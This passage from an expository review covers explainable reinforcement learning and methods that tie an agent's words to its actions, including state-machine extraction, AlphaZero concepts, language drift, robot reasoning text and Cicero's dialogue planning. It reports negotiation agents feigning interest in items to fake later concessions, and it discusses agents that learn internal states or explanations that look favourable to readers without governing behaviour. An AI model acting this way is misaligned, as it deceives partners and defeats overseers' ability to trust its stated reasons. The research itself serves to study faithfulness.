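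If we apply the intervention test by raising the breakage value for going right from −0.60 to −0.10, as if the vase were gone, the total for going right becomes 1.05 and the robot now goes right. Its reason changes too. It goes right because that is better for the exit by 0.20, which outweighs the disadvantage of 0.15 in dirt. The explanation and the behaviour change together because the robot uses the same sum for both. For this reason, Lu, Zhao and Fryen (2023), in *Causal State Distillation For Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, credit reward decomposition with avoiding some of the concerns about methods that rationalise behaviour after the fact.

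Reward decomposition is only partly post hoc, however, because the designer has to name the reward types and the agent has to learn a separate value for each. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the reward as being split before learning begins, and adds that people need further explanation before they can act on what they see. It may be possible to add a decomposition to an agent that is already trained. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* reports that existing Atari agents can be efficiently retrained to split expected reward by *when* it will arrive, with minimal effect on performance.

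A more basic limit is that the names describe what the agent gets but not the strategy it uses to get it. Suppose a network has learned to retaliate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because retaliation brings its partner back to cooperating. A decomposition into "points this round" and "points later" would show whether defecting loses or gains points later. It would have no entry for "punishment", so the agent could not announce that it was punishing its partner.

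### Extracting a state machine

A strategy like retaliation requires memory because the agent must remember that its partner defected and keep track of how far the punishment has gone. Networks that need memory are often *recurrent*, meaning they carry a list of numbers from one step to the next and update it with each observation. In principle these numbers can take any value, so the network has no short list of states that a person could inspect.

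Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert such a network into a finite-state machine as follows:

1. They run the trained agent and record its memory and its processed observations.
2. They train a small network to squeeze each memory through a bottleneck and then reconstruct it. Every number in the bottleneck must be −1, 0 or 1. A second small network does the same for the observations.
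3. They insert both bottlenecks into the original agent, so that all its memories and observations have to pass through them. If the agent now plays worse, they train it further to match the action probabilities of the original.
4. They run the new agent and list every memory code that occurs. Each code is a state, and the recorded play shows which observation leads from one state to another.
5. They merge states that behave identically.

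One run on Pong produced 373 memory codes, which merged into three states. The table lists the best-scoring machine for each of six Atari games.

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States | Kinds of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 8 | 30 |
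| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 6 | 27 |

The Bowling machine treats all observations as the same, which means that the agent ignores the screen. It plays a fixed opening sequence and then repeats a loop. Koul and colleagues remark that this isn't obvious from watching it play. A spectator might wrongly conclude that the agent was aiming at the remaining pins. In the Pong machine, by contrast, the current observation alone determines the next state, so the agent uses no memory.

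The extracted machine is necessarily faithful to the converted agent because the state determines the action, but it can differ from the original agent. In Breakout, the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The machine never does so and runs out of time, because this moment was rare in the recorded play and the bottleneck reconstructed it badly. A partner who used the machine to predict the original agent would be right only until the first board was cleared. One remedy is to deploy the machine instead of the original agent and accept the lower score.

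S#'s designers wrote its machines, so the states already had names. Koul and colleagues could not assign meanings to the states of their Atari machines, and they say that doing so would require further tools. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) also addresses how to interpret such machines, and notes that a policy can be converted into one regardless of how the agent learned it.

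Naming might be easier in a repeated game. Imagine that someone extracts this machine from a network that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| State | Action | If partner cooperates | If partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Stay in 1 | Go to 2 |
| 2 | Defect | Go to 3 | Go to 3 |
| 3 | Defect | Go to 1 | Go to 1 |

A person could label state 1 "offer", state 2 "punishment, two rounds left" and state 3 "punishment, one round left", and then attach S#'s sentences to the transitions. The labels would help a partner predict the agent, but "punishment" suggests a purpose that the machine doesn't contain. S# punishes until its partner has lost by defecting, so it stops after one round if the partner cooperates during the punishment. This machine defects twice whatever the partner does. The two behave identically against a partner that keeps defecting during the punishment, so a designer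 who had seen only such games could easily and wrongly give the machine a line like "I'll forgive you once you've paid for it".

### Concepts in AlphaZero

A state machine becomes unwieldy when an agent can face very many situations, as in chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for individual ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself and reached superhuman strength. They assumed that each idea corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, so that a weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the idea is present.

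To find such directions, they used the fact that AlphaZero searches ahead before moving. The search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Let z⁺ be the activations for a position in the preferred line and z⁻ those for a position at the same depth in a worse line. Schut and colleagues look for the simplest set of weights v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every depth.

(They reverse the inequality for plans that *avoid* something.) Suppose there are two activations instead of thousands, and the preferred line gives (0.9, 0.4) while the worse line gives (0.2, 0.5). The weights (1, 0) give scores of 0.9 and 0.2, so they separate the lines. "Simplest" means that the weights' absolute values have the smallest possible sum, which tends to leave most weights at 0.

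Schut and colleagues tested each direction by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it. They kept the direction only if that version had rarely chosen AlphaZero's move before training and learned to choose it on new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They also dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did.

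A direction may be present in AlphaZero's activations without influencing its moves. To test for influence, Schut and colleagues shifted the activations slightly along a direction and checked whether AlphaZero's play reflected the corresponding idea more closely. They used known strategic themes, each with 100 puzzles and accepted solutions. Strengthening a theme improved AlphaZero's success on that theme's puzzles, and the improvement was greater for directions that had identified their theme more accurately. This supports the method, although the test used human ideas, not the new ones that the researchers wanted to teach.

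They then showed the new ideas to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, in which case the total would have risen from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. An answer counted as correct if it matched what AlphaZero would play, so the study measures how well people can predict the agent, which a partner also needs to do. But the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied randomly chosen AlphaZero games, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The experiment with student networks did include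 a comparison with random positions, and the networks learned less from those.

The grandmasters saw examples of the ideas without a verbal explanation and had to work out what the examples had in common, which only an expert could do. One of them improved from none out of four to two out of four on an idea that combined restricting the opponent's pieces with exploiting weaknesses. Another found AlphaZero's move before the lesson in a position where space mattered more than material, but missed it in a similar position afterwards. The researchers could partly describe the ideas by measuring how they related to familiar ones such as space or king safety. But they still had no sentence that AlphaZero could have used to announce its plan, only a direction in the network and a set of examples.

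### Rationales learned from people

Researchers can also collect the sentences from people. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior" and treated the task as translating the agent's internal states and actions into English.

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a network to explain moves in Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. Sixty people played the game and explained each move aloud, which gave more than 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations. The network learned from these pairs to produce an explanation given the state of the board, the frog's position, its latest action and its remaining lives. For one forward move, it produced a first-person explanation that nothing blocked the way, so the frog could advance safely.

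They asked 128 people to rate these rationales on four questions, including whether the rationale justified the action and whether it helped the person understand it. On all four, the generated rationales did better than randomly chosen human ones, though worse than the best human ones. The moves that people saw came from human players, so the study shows that the rationales sounded right but could not show that they were faithful to an artificial agent's policy.

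The network would fail the intervention test because it receives only the board and the action, not the agent's reason for acting. Suppose an agent moves right because of a quirk of its training, and a car is on its left. The network's rationale will probably mention the car. If someone replaced the quirk with a real reason to avoid the car, the board and the action would be the same, and so would the rationale. If the agent moved left instead, the rationale would change to suit that move.

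In a second study, 65 people compared two versions of the network. One used only the area around the frog, which was all a simple reinforcement learner needed to play well. The other used the whole board. Most people preferred the whole-board version, by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent and 46 to 17 for explaining a mistake. They liked the longer view and detail in its explanations. But if the agent sees only its surroundings, a distant log mentioned in a rationale did not influence the move. Rewarding a system for explanations that people prefer could therefore make its explanations less faithful.

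Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales need not reveal the agent's real decision process, and say that giving this up makes them quick and easy for non-experts to understand. That may be acceptable for a game character, but a partner deciding whether to trust the agent needs the real reason, because it determines what the agent will do when the car is gone. Language models also learned to explain from human text, on a far larger scale, so there is the same question of whether their self-reports give the real reasons for what they do.

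### What a partner needs

Another option is to show people the behaviour itself. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) retrieves video clips of an agent in response to a user's query, such as one for clips that start in lane 1 of a motorway and end in lane 4. The user can then narrow the query, for instance to cases where the agent was behind another car throughout. In one of two user studies, laypeople were able to write and understand such queries. In the other, people with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent, and did better with the system than with a fixed selection of clips. The researchers also saw participants form hypotheses about the agent and then reject them.

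Clips show what the agent actually did, and making them requires no access to its network. But they don't show why the agent did it, and users need time to study them. They therefore suit an engineer checking an agent before its release better than a partner in the middle of a game, who has only a few seconds and wants to know about the next move.

Explanations of single actions often refer to the future. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain behaviour through the states an agent expects to reach and 10 that use expected rewards. An ordinary value estimate combines these expectations into one number. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) break that number down into a sequence of expected outcomes for each action, which is closer to a plan.

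Explanations can also correct a partner's view of the task. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system by Tabrez and colleagues that helps a human collaborator who has misunderstood what earns reward. It also covers a system by Fukuchi and colleagues in which an agent describes its future behaviour by reusing the instructions that people gave it during training. These instructions supply the vocabulary the agent would otherwise lack, but only for behaviour they covered.

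A forecast is still not enough when the agent's next move depends on the partner. If the three-state machine above is playing someone who has always cooperated, its expected future is mutual cooperation, which is accurate as long as nothing changes. But the partner wants to know what happens after a defection, and the forecast omits this. The machine's table includes it, as do S#'s threats. An extracted state machine is therefore probably the most useful of these methods for cooperation, if someone can name its states, because it gives the agent's response to each possible move by the partner.

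A readable internal state can hurt an agent when its interests conflict with those of the person reading it. The people in these studies were teachers, testers or students, who could not gain at the agent's expense. In Chicken, however, a driver who can read that the other intends to swerve can go straight. S# could stop signaling when a partner took advantage of it, but an outside readout reveals the state whether or not that helps the agent.

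An agent that keeps learning could also undermine the readout. These methods work partly because the agent's reward never depended on what the researchers found. Once partners respond to the readout, internal states that produce a favourable one lead to more reward, so training will favour them whatever the agent then does. The network could develop a direction that looks like "intends to cooperate" but has little effect on its moves. Schut and colleagues' nudging test would detect this failure, but designers would have to repeat the test after the agent has learned from its partners' reactions, because earlier results would no longer apply.

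## Tying words to the world and to actions through training

An explanation extracted after training depends on someone finding and naming the right internal state. Designers can instead train the agent with language from the start, so that training connects its words to the world and to its actions. For Toquebiau's agents, training connected words only to what the agents saw, not to what they did next.

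### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem*. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it as the problem of how an AI system's symbols can be meaningful in themselves, independently of the people who interpret them. Harnad gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) recounts that he compared this to a merry-go-round, because every definition leads to more characters that the learner can't read.

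In Harnad's proposed solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains it, a system first uses its senses to learn to tell objects apart and sort them into categories. A basic set of words gets its meaning from those categories, and combinations of these words can then supply the rest of the language. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

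Some researchers reject the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* calls it ill-posed because it inherits early AI's view of symbols, and cites a paper in which Luc Steels declares it solved. Language models have revived the debate because they learn words largely from other words. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through perception and movement, from indirect grounding, through verbal descriptions.

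A partner in a game can ignore most of this dispute, because it only needs the agent's words to vary reliably with the things they are about. "There is a cup on the left" is about an object, so a camera can help. "I'll take the cup" is about the agent's own plan, and practice at recognising cups will not connect the sentence to that plan.

### Following instructions

The most common way to connect language with behaviour is *instruction following*. Researchers collect examples of an observation o, an instruction m and the correct action a, and train a network to produce P(a | o, m). If training works, a robot told to "pick up the cup" does so.

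This mapping runs from words to actions, so it makes the agent a competent listener. Announcing a plan requires a mapping from the agent's internal state to words, and an instruction follower may not be able to produce words at all. A designer could try to run the network backwards with Bayes' rule, by asking which instruction would best account for what the robot is doing:

P(m | a, o) ∝ P(a | o, m) · P(m).

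Suppose the robot drives towards a shelf that holds a cup and a book. Either "fetch the cup" or "fetch the book" would have produced this movement, so if the two were equally common, the backward calculation gives each a probability of 0.5. The robot may already be committed to the cup, but the calculation uses only its visible behaviour. The Frogger rationales have the same weakness, because they also came from the action and the surroundings.

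Even the forward mapping can be weaker than it looks. *Vision-language-action models* (VLAs) turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands, and usually build on a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket. The model made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters, and when the dressing was gone, it grasped at the air where the bottle used to be. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), when the instruction was changed to name another object in the scene, the models still went for the original one in nearly all cases.

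These models had apparently learned to recognise the scene and replay the movements that went with it. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, the instruction adds no information, and a test on familiar scenes can't show whether the model uses it. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports that a model clearly separated opposite instructions when it saw the usual image, but no longer did so reliably with a mismatched image of the same scene.

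Other results show that the tested models do use language, but unevenly. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), random sentences lowered the success of all four models, by amounts that depended on the task. Wulff (2026) found in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that two leading models reacted strongly to changes in directional words and to empty instructions, but much less to references to objects that weren't there.

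### A sentence between the plan and the action

An agent can also write instructions for itself. In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) split an agent into two networks. An *instructor* generates an order in English from the current situation, and an *executor* turns the order into detailed actions. The agent played a strategy game in which two sides mine resources, construct buildings and fight with units such as archers, cavalry and dragons.

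The training data came from pairs of people who played 5,392 games against computer opponents. In each pair, an instructor wrote instructions but could not use the controls, and an executor used the controls with the task of following the instructions rather than winning. The instructors wrote 76,045 instructions, about 14 per game, and each corresponded to roughly seven low-level actions. Hu and colleagues trained one network to imitate the instructors and another to imitate the executors. During play, the instructor network chose from the 500 most common instructions, and the executor network took the five latest into account.

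They compared this agent with a network that imitated the human actions directly, without any instructions. The table shows how often different versions won against that baseline.

| How the executor reads an instruction | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions (baseline against itself) | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| As one indivisible code | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| As a set of words, ignoring their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
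| As words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

Splitting the decision in two helped even when each instruction was just a code number. Letting the executor read the words helped further, presumably because an executor that has learned "build 2 archers" and "build 3 dragons" can make a good attempt at "build 3 archers". A larger set of instructions also helped. With only 50 to choose from, the best version won 47.8% of its games.

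In S#, the internal state produces the message and the action separately. Here the message comes in between, so that

P(a | o) = Σ P(a | o, m) · P(m | o), summed over the possible instructions m.

If someone replaces the instruction "attack the tower" with "retreat south" before the executor reads it, the army should retreat. The instruction is then a cause of the behaviour, and anyone who reads it learns the plan before the agent acts. Because the instruction is itself the plan, nobody has to check whether it accurately reports a hidden one.

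The link between instructions and actions depends on the executor, which sees the game as well as the instruction and so could learn a rule P(a | o, m) that hardly depends on m. Hu and colleagues noticed that their executor sometimes acted without being told to. They attribute this partly to its copying people who did the same and partly to a failure to learn how actions depend on instructions. The instructor also sometimes ordered attacks with units the agent didn't have. The win rates show that the instructions were useful on the whole, but an eavesdropper can't use them to judge how far to rely on any one instruction.

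An executor could also obey consistently but give the words another meaning. If the instructor wrote "build archers" whenever dragons were needed, and the executor built dragons in response, the agent would play just as well, but anyone reading the instruction would expect archers. Imitation prevented this because thousands of human examples taught the instructor when to write "archers" and the executor what to build in response. Hu and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as the next step, but a reward for winning does nothing to preserve those meanings.

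### Language drift

Researchers call it *language drift* when agents that begin with human language and then train for reward keep the vocabulary but shift its meanings. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) encountered it in *Deal or No Deal?*, when they trained networks to bargain in English. Two players divided a few books, hats and balls, and each knew only what the items were worth to itself. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues and then practised against a partner to increase their scores.

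When both partners kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one partner, so that the other had to stay intelligible to a model that still used words as people do. After every four updates to increase reward, they also gave the learning partner one update on the human dialogues.

These precautions mostly preserved the English, but some words still changed meaning. Lewis and colleagues also had some agents plan ahead. These agents drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average score. Agents that combined this planning with reward training would open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the human dialogues, such words usually came just before the end, so the agents had probably learned that using them made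 a partner more likely to accept. "Deal" still influenced the listener but no longer indicated that the speaker had accepted an offer.

In negotiations with people, these agents averaged 4.6 points out of 10 and their partners 4.2. Agents that only imitated averaged 4.7 and their partners 5.8. But only 57.2% of negotiations with these agents ended in agreement, compared with 76.5% for the agents that only imitated, because people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

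The agents also learned to feign interest in items worthless to them, so that they could later give those items up as a "concession". This deception differs from drift because a false claim to want the books works only if "I want the books" keeps its ordinary meaning. Measures against drift therefore can't prevent it.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a task that let them measure drift directly. One network translated a French caption into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already learned to translate. Lee and colleagues then trained both networks further, rewarding the first according to the probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption given the first network's message. The reward did not require that message to remain English.

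To hold it in place, they added two terms to the reward:

reward = log P(German | message) + β₁ · log P(message) + β₂ · log P(image | message).

The second term comes from a language model and is high when the message looks like normal English. The third comes from a network that matches captions to photographs, and is high when the message fits the picture that the French caption describes. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much each term counts. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The language model in these runs was trained on Wikipedia articles.

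| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Plus picture matching | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Plus normal English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Plus both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. One pair of networks came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions that should have contained "child". The German network still wrote "Kind" (German for "child"), so the substitution did not disrupt communication between the two.

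The language model prevents gibberish but does not check meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a message about two elephants and a lion that becomes a fluent remark about democracy. Picture matching addresses meaning, and they saw no swaps like "punk" when they used both constraints. Its measured benefit was modest, adding 2 points to the English score here and about 1 point when the language model had learned from picture captions. These figures are averages over three runs, which often varied by more than a point. The constraints did not hurt performance on this task, since the German was best when the English stayed closest to normal.

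A photograph can show whether "child" is the right word. An intention can't be photographed, so the closest check on "I'll turn left" is to compare the sentence with what the agent then does. Robots that write down their next step are well suited to this comparison.

### Robots that write before they move

Some recent VLAs generate a short text before each movement. The model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) breaks a task such as sorting clothes by colour into small steps, for example moving the gripper closer to the clothes, and then converts each step into motion. Generating this text noticeably improved its progress on long tasks. People can also use the text to predict what the robot will do next, if the robot's movements depend on the text.

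Training doesn't guarantee this. *Do What You Say* (2025) gives the usual objective as a weighted sum of two errors, one for the text and one for the action. A model can reduce the first by writing plausible plans and the second by predicting the right movement from the camera image, without linking the two. Like Hu's executor, it can use the image and ignore the sentence. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define a text as faithful if the action follows it whatever the image suggests. For example, if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right.

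*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a new text before every ten steps of movement. The test swaps the names of objects in the instruction, the model's own text or both, so that "turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cream cheese box". The ten tasks share one scene, so the image alone cannot show which task is correct. Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

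| Instruction | Model's own text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the robot received the same wrong instruction in both, and only the text between instruction and action differed. Correct text raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. The text therefore influenced the robot's actions and was not just commentary on the image.

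Other factors also affected success, however. Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but a 38-point gap remained. Some of the gap could come from the conflict between the two texts, or from the procedure for inserting the replacement. They did not measure how that procedure affected success.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) edited the text of the same model and got a very different result. It used a version of LIBERO with altered textures, lighting and clutter, but left the instructions intact. The robot succeeded in 86% of 100 episodes with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the text's description of the robot's grip, the objects, their positions or the next action gave success rates between 87% and 91%. With so few episodes, the experiment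 could have missed effects of up to about 10 percentage points.

They also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the text. When the text described an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly during the next ten steps in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Many of the cases with little movement may not be mismatches, since the text can describe a grasp while the robot is still approaching the object. But when the gripper did move, it moved in the described direction only 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

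The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Trinh and colleagues found that wrong object names in the text lowered scores by about 19 points on tasks where only language determined the goal, but by only 3 to 6 points on LIBERO's other task sets. DeepThinkVLA probably uses its text mainly to select which object to act on, and only when the image doesn't make that clear. In Karnik's tests, changing the text changed many individual gripper commands, but in no consistent direction. A person watching this robot could therefore put some trust in the object named in its text, but little in the text's description of its gripper.

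Models also differ in how much they rely on their text. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another robot model, GraspVLA, in which the text described one task and the instructions another. The model carried out the task in the text 94.2% of the time and never carried out the instructed task. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that paired the situation from one decision with most of the reasoning from another. Language models preferred the action that matched the reasoning in 68.9% of 396 pairs.

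Driving models also vary in how much their written reasoning affects their driving. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), deleting the reasoning barely changed the planned route, whereas deleting the data on navigation and the car's own motion changed it greatly. But Karnik and colleagues found that the text does affect how the model Alpamayo 1.5 drives. In one scene, the model approached a yellow left-turn arrow and wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When they replaced this with a sentence about stopping for the arrow, the car slowed down.

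They then built a system that steers the model away from mistaken sentences as it writes them. The share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions fell from 46 to 32 in the 300 simulated drives where the unaided model had strayed furthest from the reference route. Over all 888 drives, collisions fell only from 144 to 136. The same kind of steering also corrected many of DeepThinkVLA's statements, but that model's success rate stayed at about 78%.

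### Training the action to match the text

Reward training can weaken the link between a robot's text and its movements, much as it loosened the meaning of "Deal". Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from a driving model before and after this training. The planned routes often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

They responded by making consistency part of the reward. A second network, Pinocchio, checks five links: whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the route fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. On about 20,000 drives in Germany, a model rewarded only for accurate routes passed all five checks 43.4% of the time. A model trained with Pinocchio's score added to the reward passed 61.4% of the time, but its routes were about 4% less accurate.

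This is a real improvement, but Gemini, the AI model that judged these results, had also labelled Pinocchio's training examples, so the model may partly have learned to score well with Gemini in particular. Foutter and colleagues also point out that matching text and action don't prove that the text caused the action. In a harder test, they edited dangers such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. The model trained only for accurate routes wrote that it should slow down for the cyclist but sped up, while the model trained with Pinocchio braked. Across all the scenes, however, the Pinocchio-trained model responded properly in both text and route in only five (7.6%), compared with about three for each of the other models.

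Stopping to write before every movement also slows a robot down, so *Fast ECoT* (2025) reuses earlier text. In one variant, the model writes while the robot is already moving. To test how much the text matters, the experimenters forced the model to act after only part of its reasoning and measured how far that action was from the final one. The variant that wrote while moving generally depended less on its text, probably because the text lagged behind the situation.

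*Do What You Say* instead leaves the text unchanged and selects, from several possible movements, one that carries out the written plan. This makes the robot's movements follow its text regardless of what the network learned. The robot becomes easier to predict, but it also acts on mistakes in the text, so it can act only as well as it writes. Trinh's robot did worse when it followed text that named the wrong object, and *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that writing before acting can make stronger models perform worse.

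## Dialogue generated from an explicit plan

If an agent writes a sentence and then acts, the sentence is useful only if the action matches it. Designers can instead have a planner choose the actions first and record them as an *intent*, which a language model then puts into words. Because the agent also carries out the intent, designers don't have to train the link from state to action, only the wording. S# had the same structure, except that Crandall and colleagues drew its speech from a fixed list.

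### Separating strategy from wording

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, built agents of this kind to haggle over second-hand goods. Lewis and colleagues had trained single networks to learn strategy and language together, and reward training had damaged the language. He and colleagues therefore put a *coarse dialogue act*, a short code for a message's strategic move, between strategy and language. If a buyer writes that $275 is a little high for a ten-year-old television and asks about $150, the code is propose(150).

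Their agent has three parts:

1. A *parser* uses keyword rules to turn the partner's message into an act. For example, the first price anyone mentions is a proposal, and a new price after that is a counter-offer.
2. A *manager*, which is a trained network, chooses the agent's next act. It sees the item and the earlier acts but none of the wording.
3. A *generator* looks through human dialogues for messages that made the same move in a similar context, picks one, and fills in the manager's price.

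The price in the agent's message is therefore always the one the manager chose, but the rest of the message is less closely connected to the agent's state. If a buyer asks about scratches, the manager may choose the act "inform", which doesn't specify an answer. The generator then reuses a reply that a person once gave, possibly about a different item. He et al. say the acts are not meant to capture a message's full meaning. A buyer could rely on this agent's bargaining position more than on its description of the goods.

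He and colleagues first trained agents to imitate people and then rewarded them for profit, fair deals or long conversations. People who chatted with the agents rated from 1 to 5 how reasonably human their behaviour was. Human partners scored 4.3.

| Training | Network that writes the words itself | Network that chooses dialogue acts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Reward for profit | 1.7 | 2.8 |
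| Reward for fairness | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Reward for length | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Reward training reduced the word-writing agents to a few stock phrases. Their three most common sentences made up 82% to 100% of everything they wrote. The act-choosing agents avoided this because the reward could change which act they chose but not the human sentences that expressed it.

However, good wording doesn't guarantee a good strategy. The act-choosing agent trained for profit would not compromise on price, and only 22% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 91% between people. He and colleagues attribute this to its simulated practice partner, which gave in after a few refusals. Because the acts were readable, the researchers could also write part of the strategy by hand. An agent that followed human patterns of acts but always split the difference on price reached a deal 75% of the time.

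Reward can also weaken the link between a dialogue act and what the agent does next. The agent rewarded for length tended to delay submitting an offer even after it had agreed on a deal. Its English was intact, but "deal" had become a weaker sign that it was about to submit an offer.

### Labelling human messages with intents

Meta's Cicero applied the design to Diplomacy, a much harder game. Seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers and compete for 34 cities and regions known as supply centres. On each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their moves at once. Players need allies because a unit can seldom advance without support from another, but agreements are not binding.

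*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) defines the intent of a message as the moves its sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended with that message. Like S#'s plans, an intent covers both players.

To learn how to word intents, the language model needed messages paired with the intents behind them. Meta had 40,408 games with 12.9 million human messages, but the players had not recorded their intents. Their later moves are a poor substitute, because a player may write "I'll support you" and then attack. A network trained on that pair would learn to express an attack as "I'll support you". The same mislabeling occurs if the player was sincere but a later message changed the plan.

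Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain the solution in the supplement to the same paper:

1. They removed likely lies. For each turn, a language model estimated how probable it was that someone would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.
2. On the remaining turns, they trained an *intent model* to predict players' moves from the conversation and the board.
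3. To label a message, they cut off the conversation straight after it and added a line from each player saying that they had entered those orders. The intent model then predicted the moves. The cut hid later changes of plan, and the added lines made the model treat the message's proposal as settled.
4. They trained the dialogue model to reproduce each human message from the board, the conversation and the intent label.

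On a small set of hand-labelled messages, the predicted intents contained the right move 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The dialogue model thus learned from a version of Diplomacy in which people mostly mean what they say. Reward training could not undo this, because Cicero's planner was trained through self-play without conversation.

### From plan to message

During a game, the planner supplies the intents. It starts by predicting what the other players will do, which requires deciding how far to believe them. An imitation network gives τ(a), the probability that a human in that position would make move a after that conversation. A value network gives Q(a), how good the move would be for the player. The planner combines them as

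P(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit. (The planner repeats the calculation for both players, because the value of each one's moves depends on the other's.)

Suppose England has agreed to withdraw a fleet. The imitation network assigns a probability of 80% to withdrawal and 20% to attack, but England can expect 0.15 of the final score by attacking and only 0.10 by withdrawing. The predicted chance of attack is 21% with λ = 1, 40% with λ = 0.05, and 97% with λ = 0.01. Cicero uses a range of λ values. It discounts a promise that the speaker would gain by breaking, though it never classifies a message as honest or deceptive. Farrell and Rabin's listener, who asks whether an announcement is self-committing, reasons in much the same way.

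Cicero then chooses its own move by maximising

u(a) + λ · log τ(a), with λ = 0.003,

where u(a) is the value of the move against the predicted moves of the others, and τ(a) is again the probability that a human would make it after the same conversation. For the recipient's half of the intent, Cicero considers moves that the recipient might plausibly make and picks the one that is best for Cicero. The intent also includes moves for later turns, but these come from the imitation network, not the planner. When Cicero talks about next year, it is therefore mostly saying what a person might say.

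The dialogue model generates candidate messages from the intent, and several filters reject bad ones. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and in tournament games they rejected 53% of the candidates. A *correspondence filter* uses the intent model to estimate how likely Cicero's planned move is before and after the message, and blocks the message if it makes the move noticeably less likely. In sensitive situations, a *value filter* predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidates and discards the three that would leave Cicero worst off.

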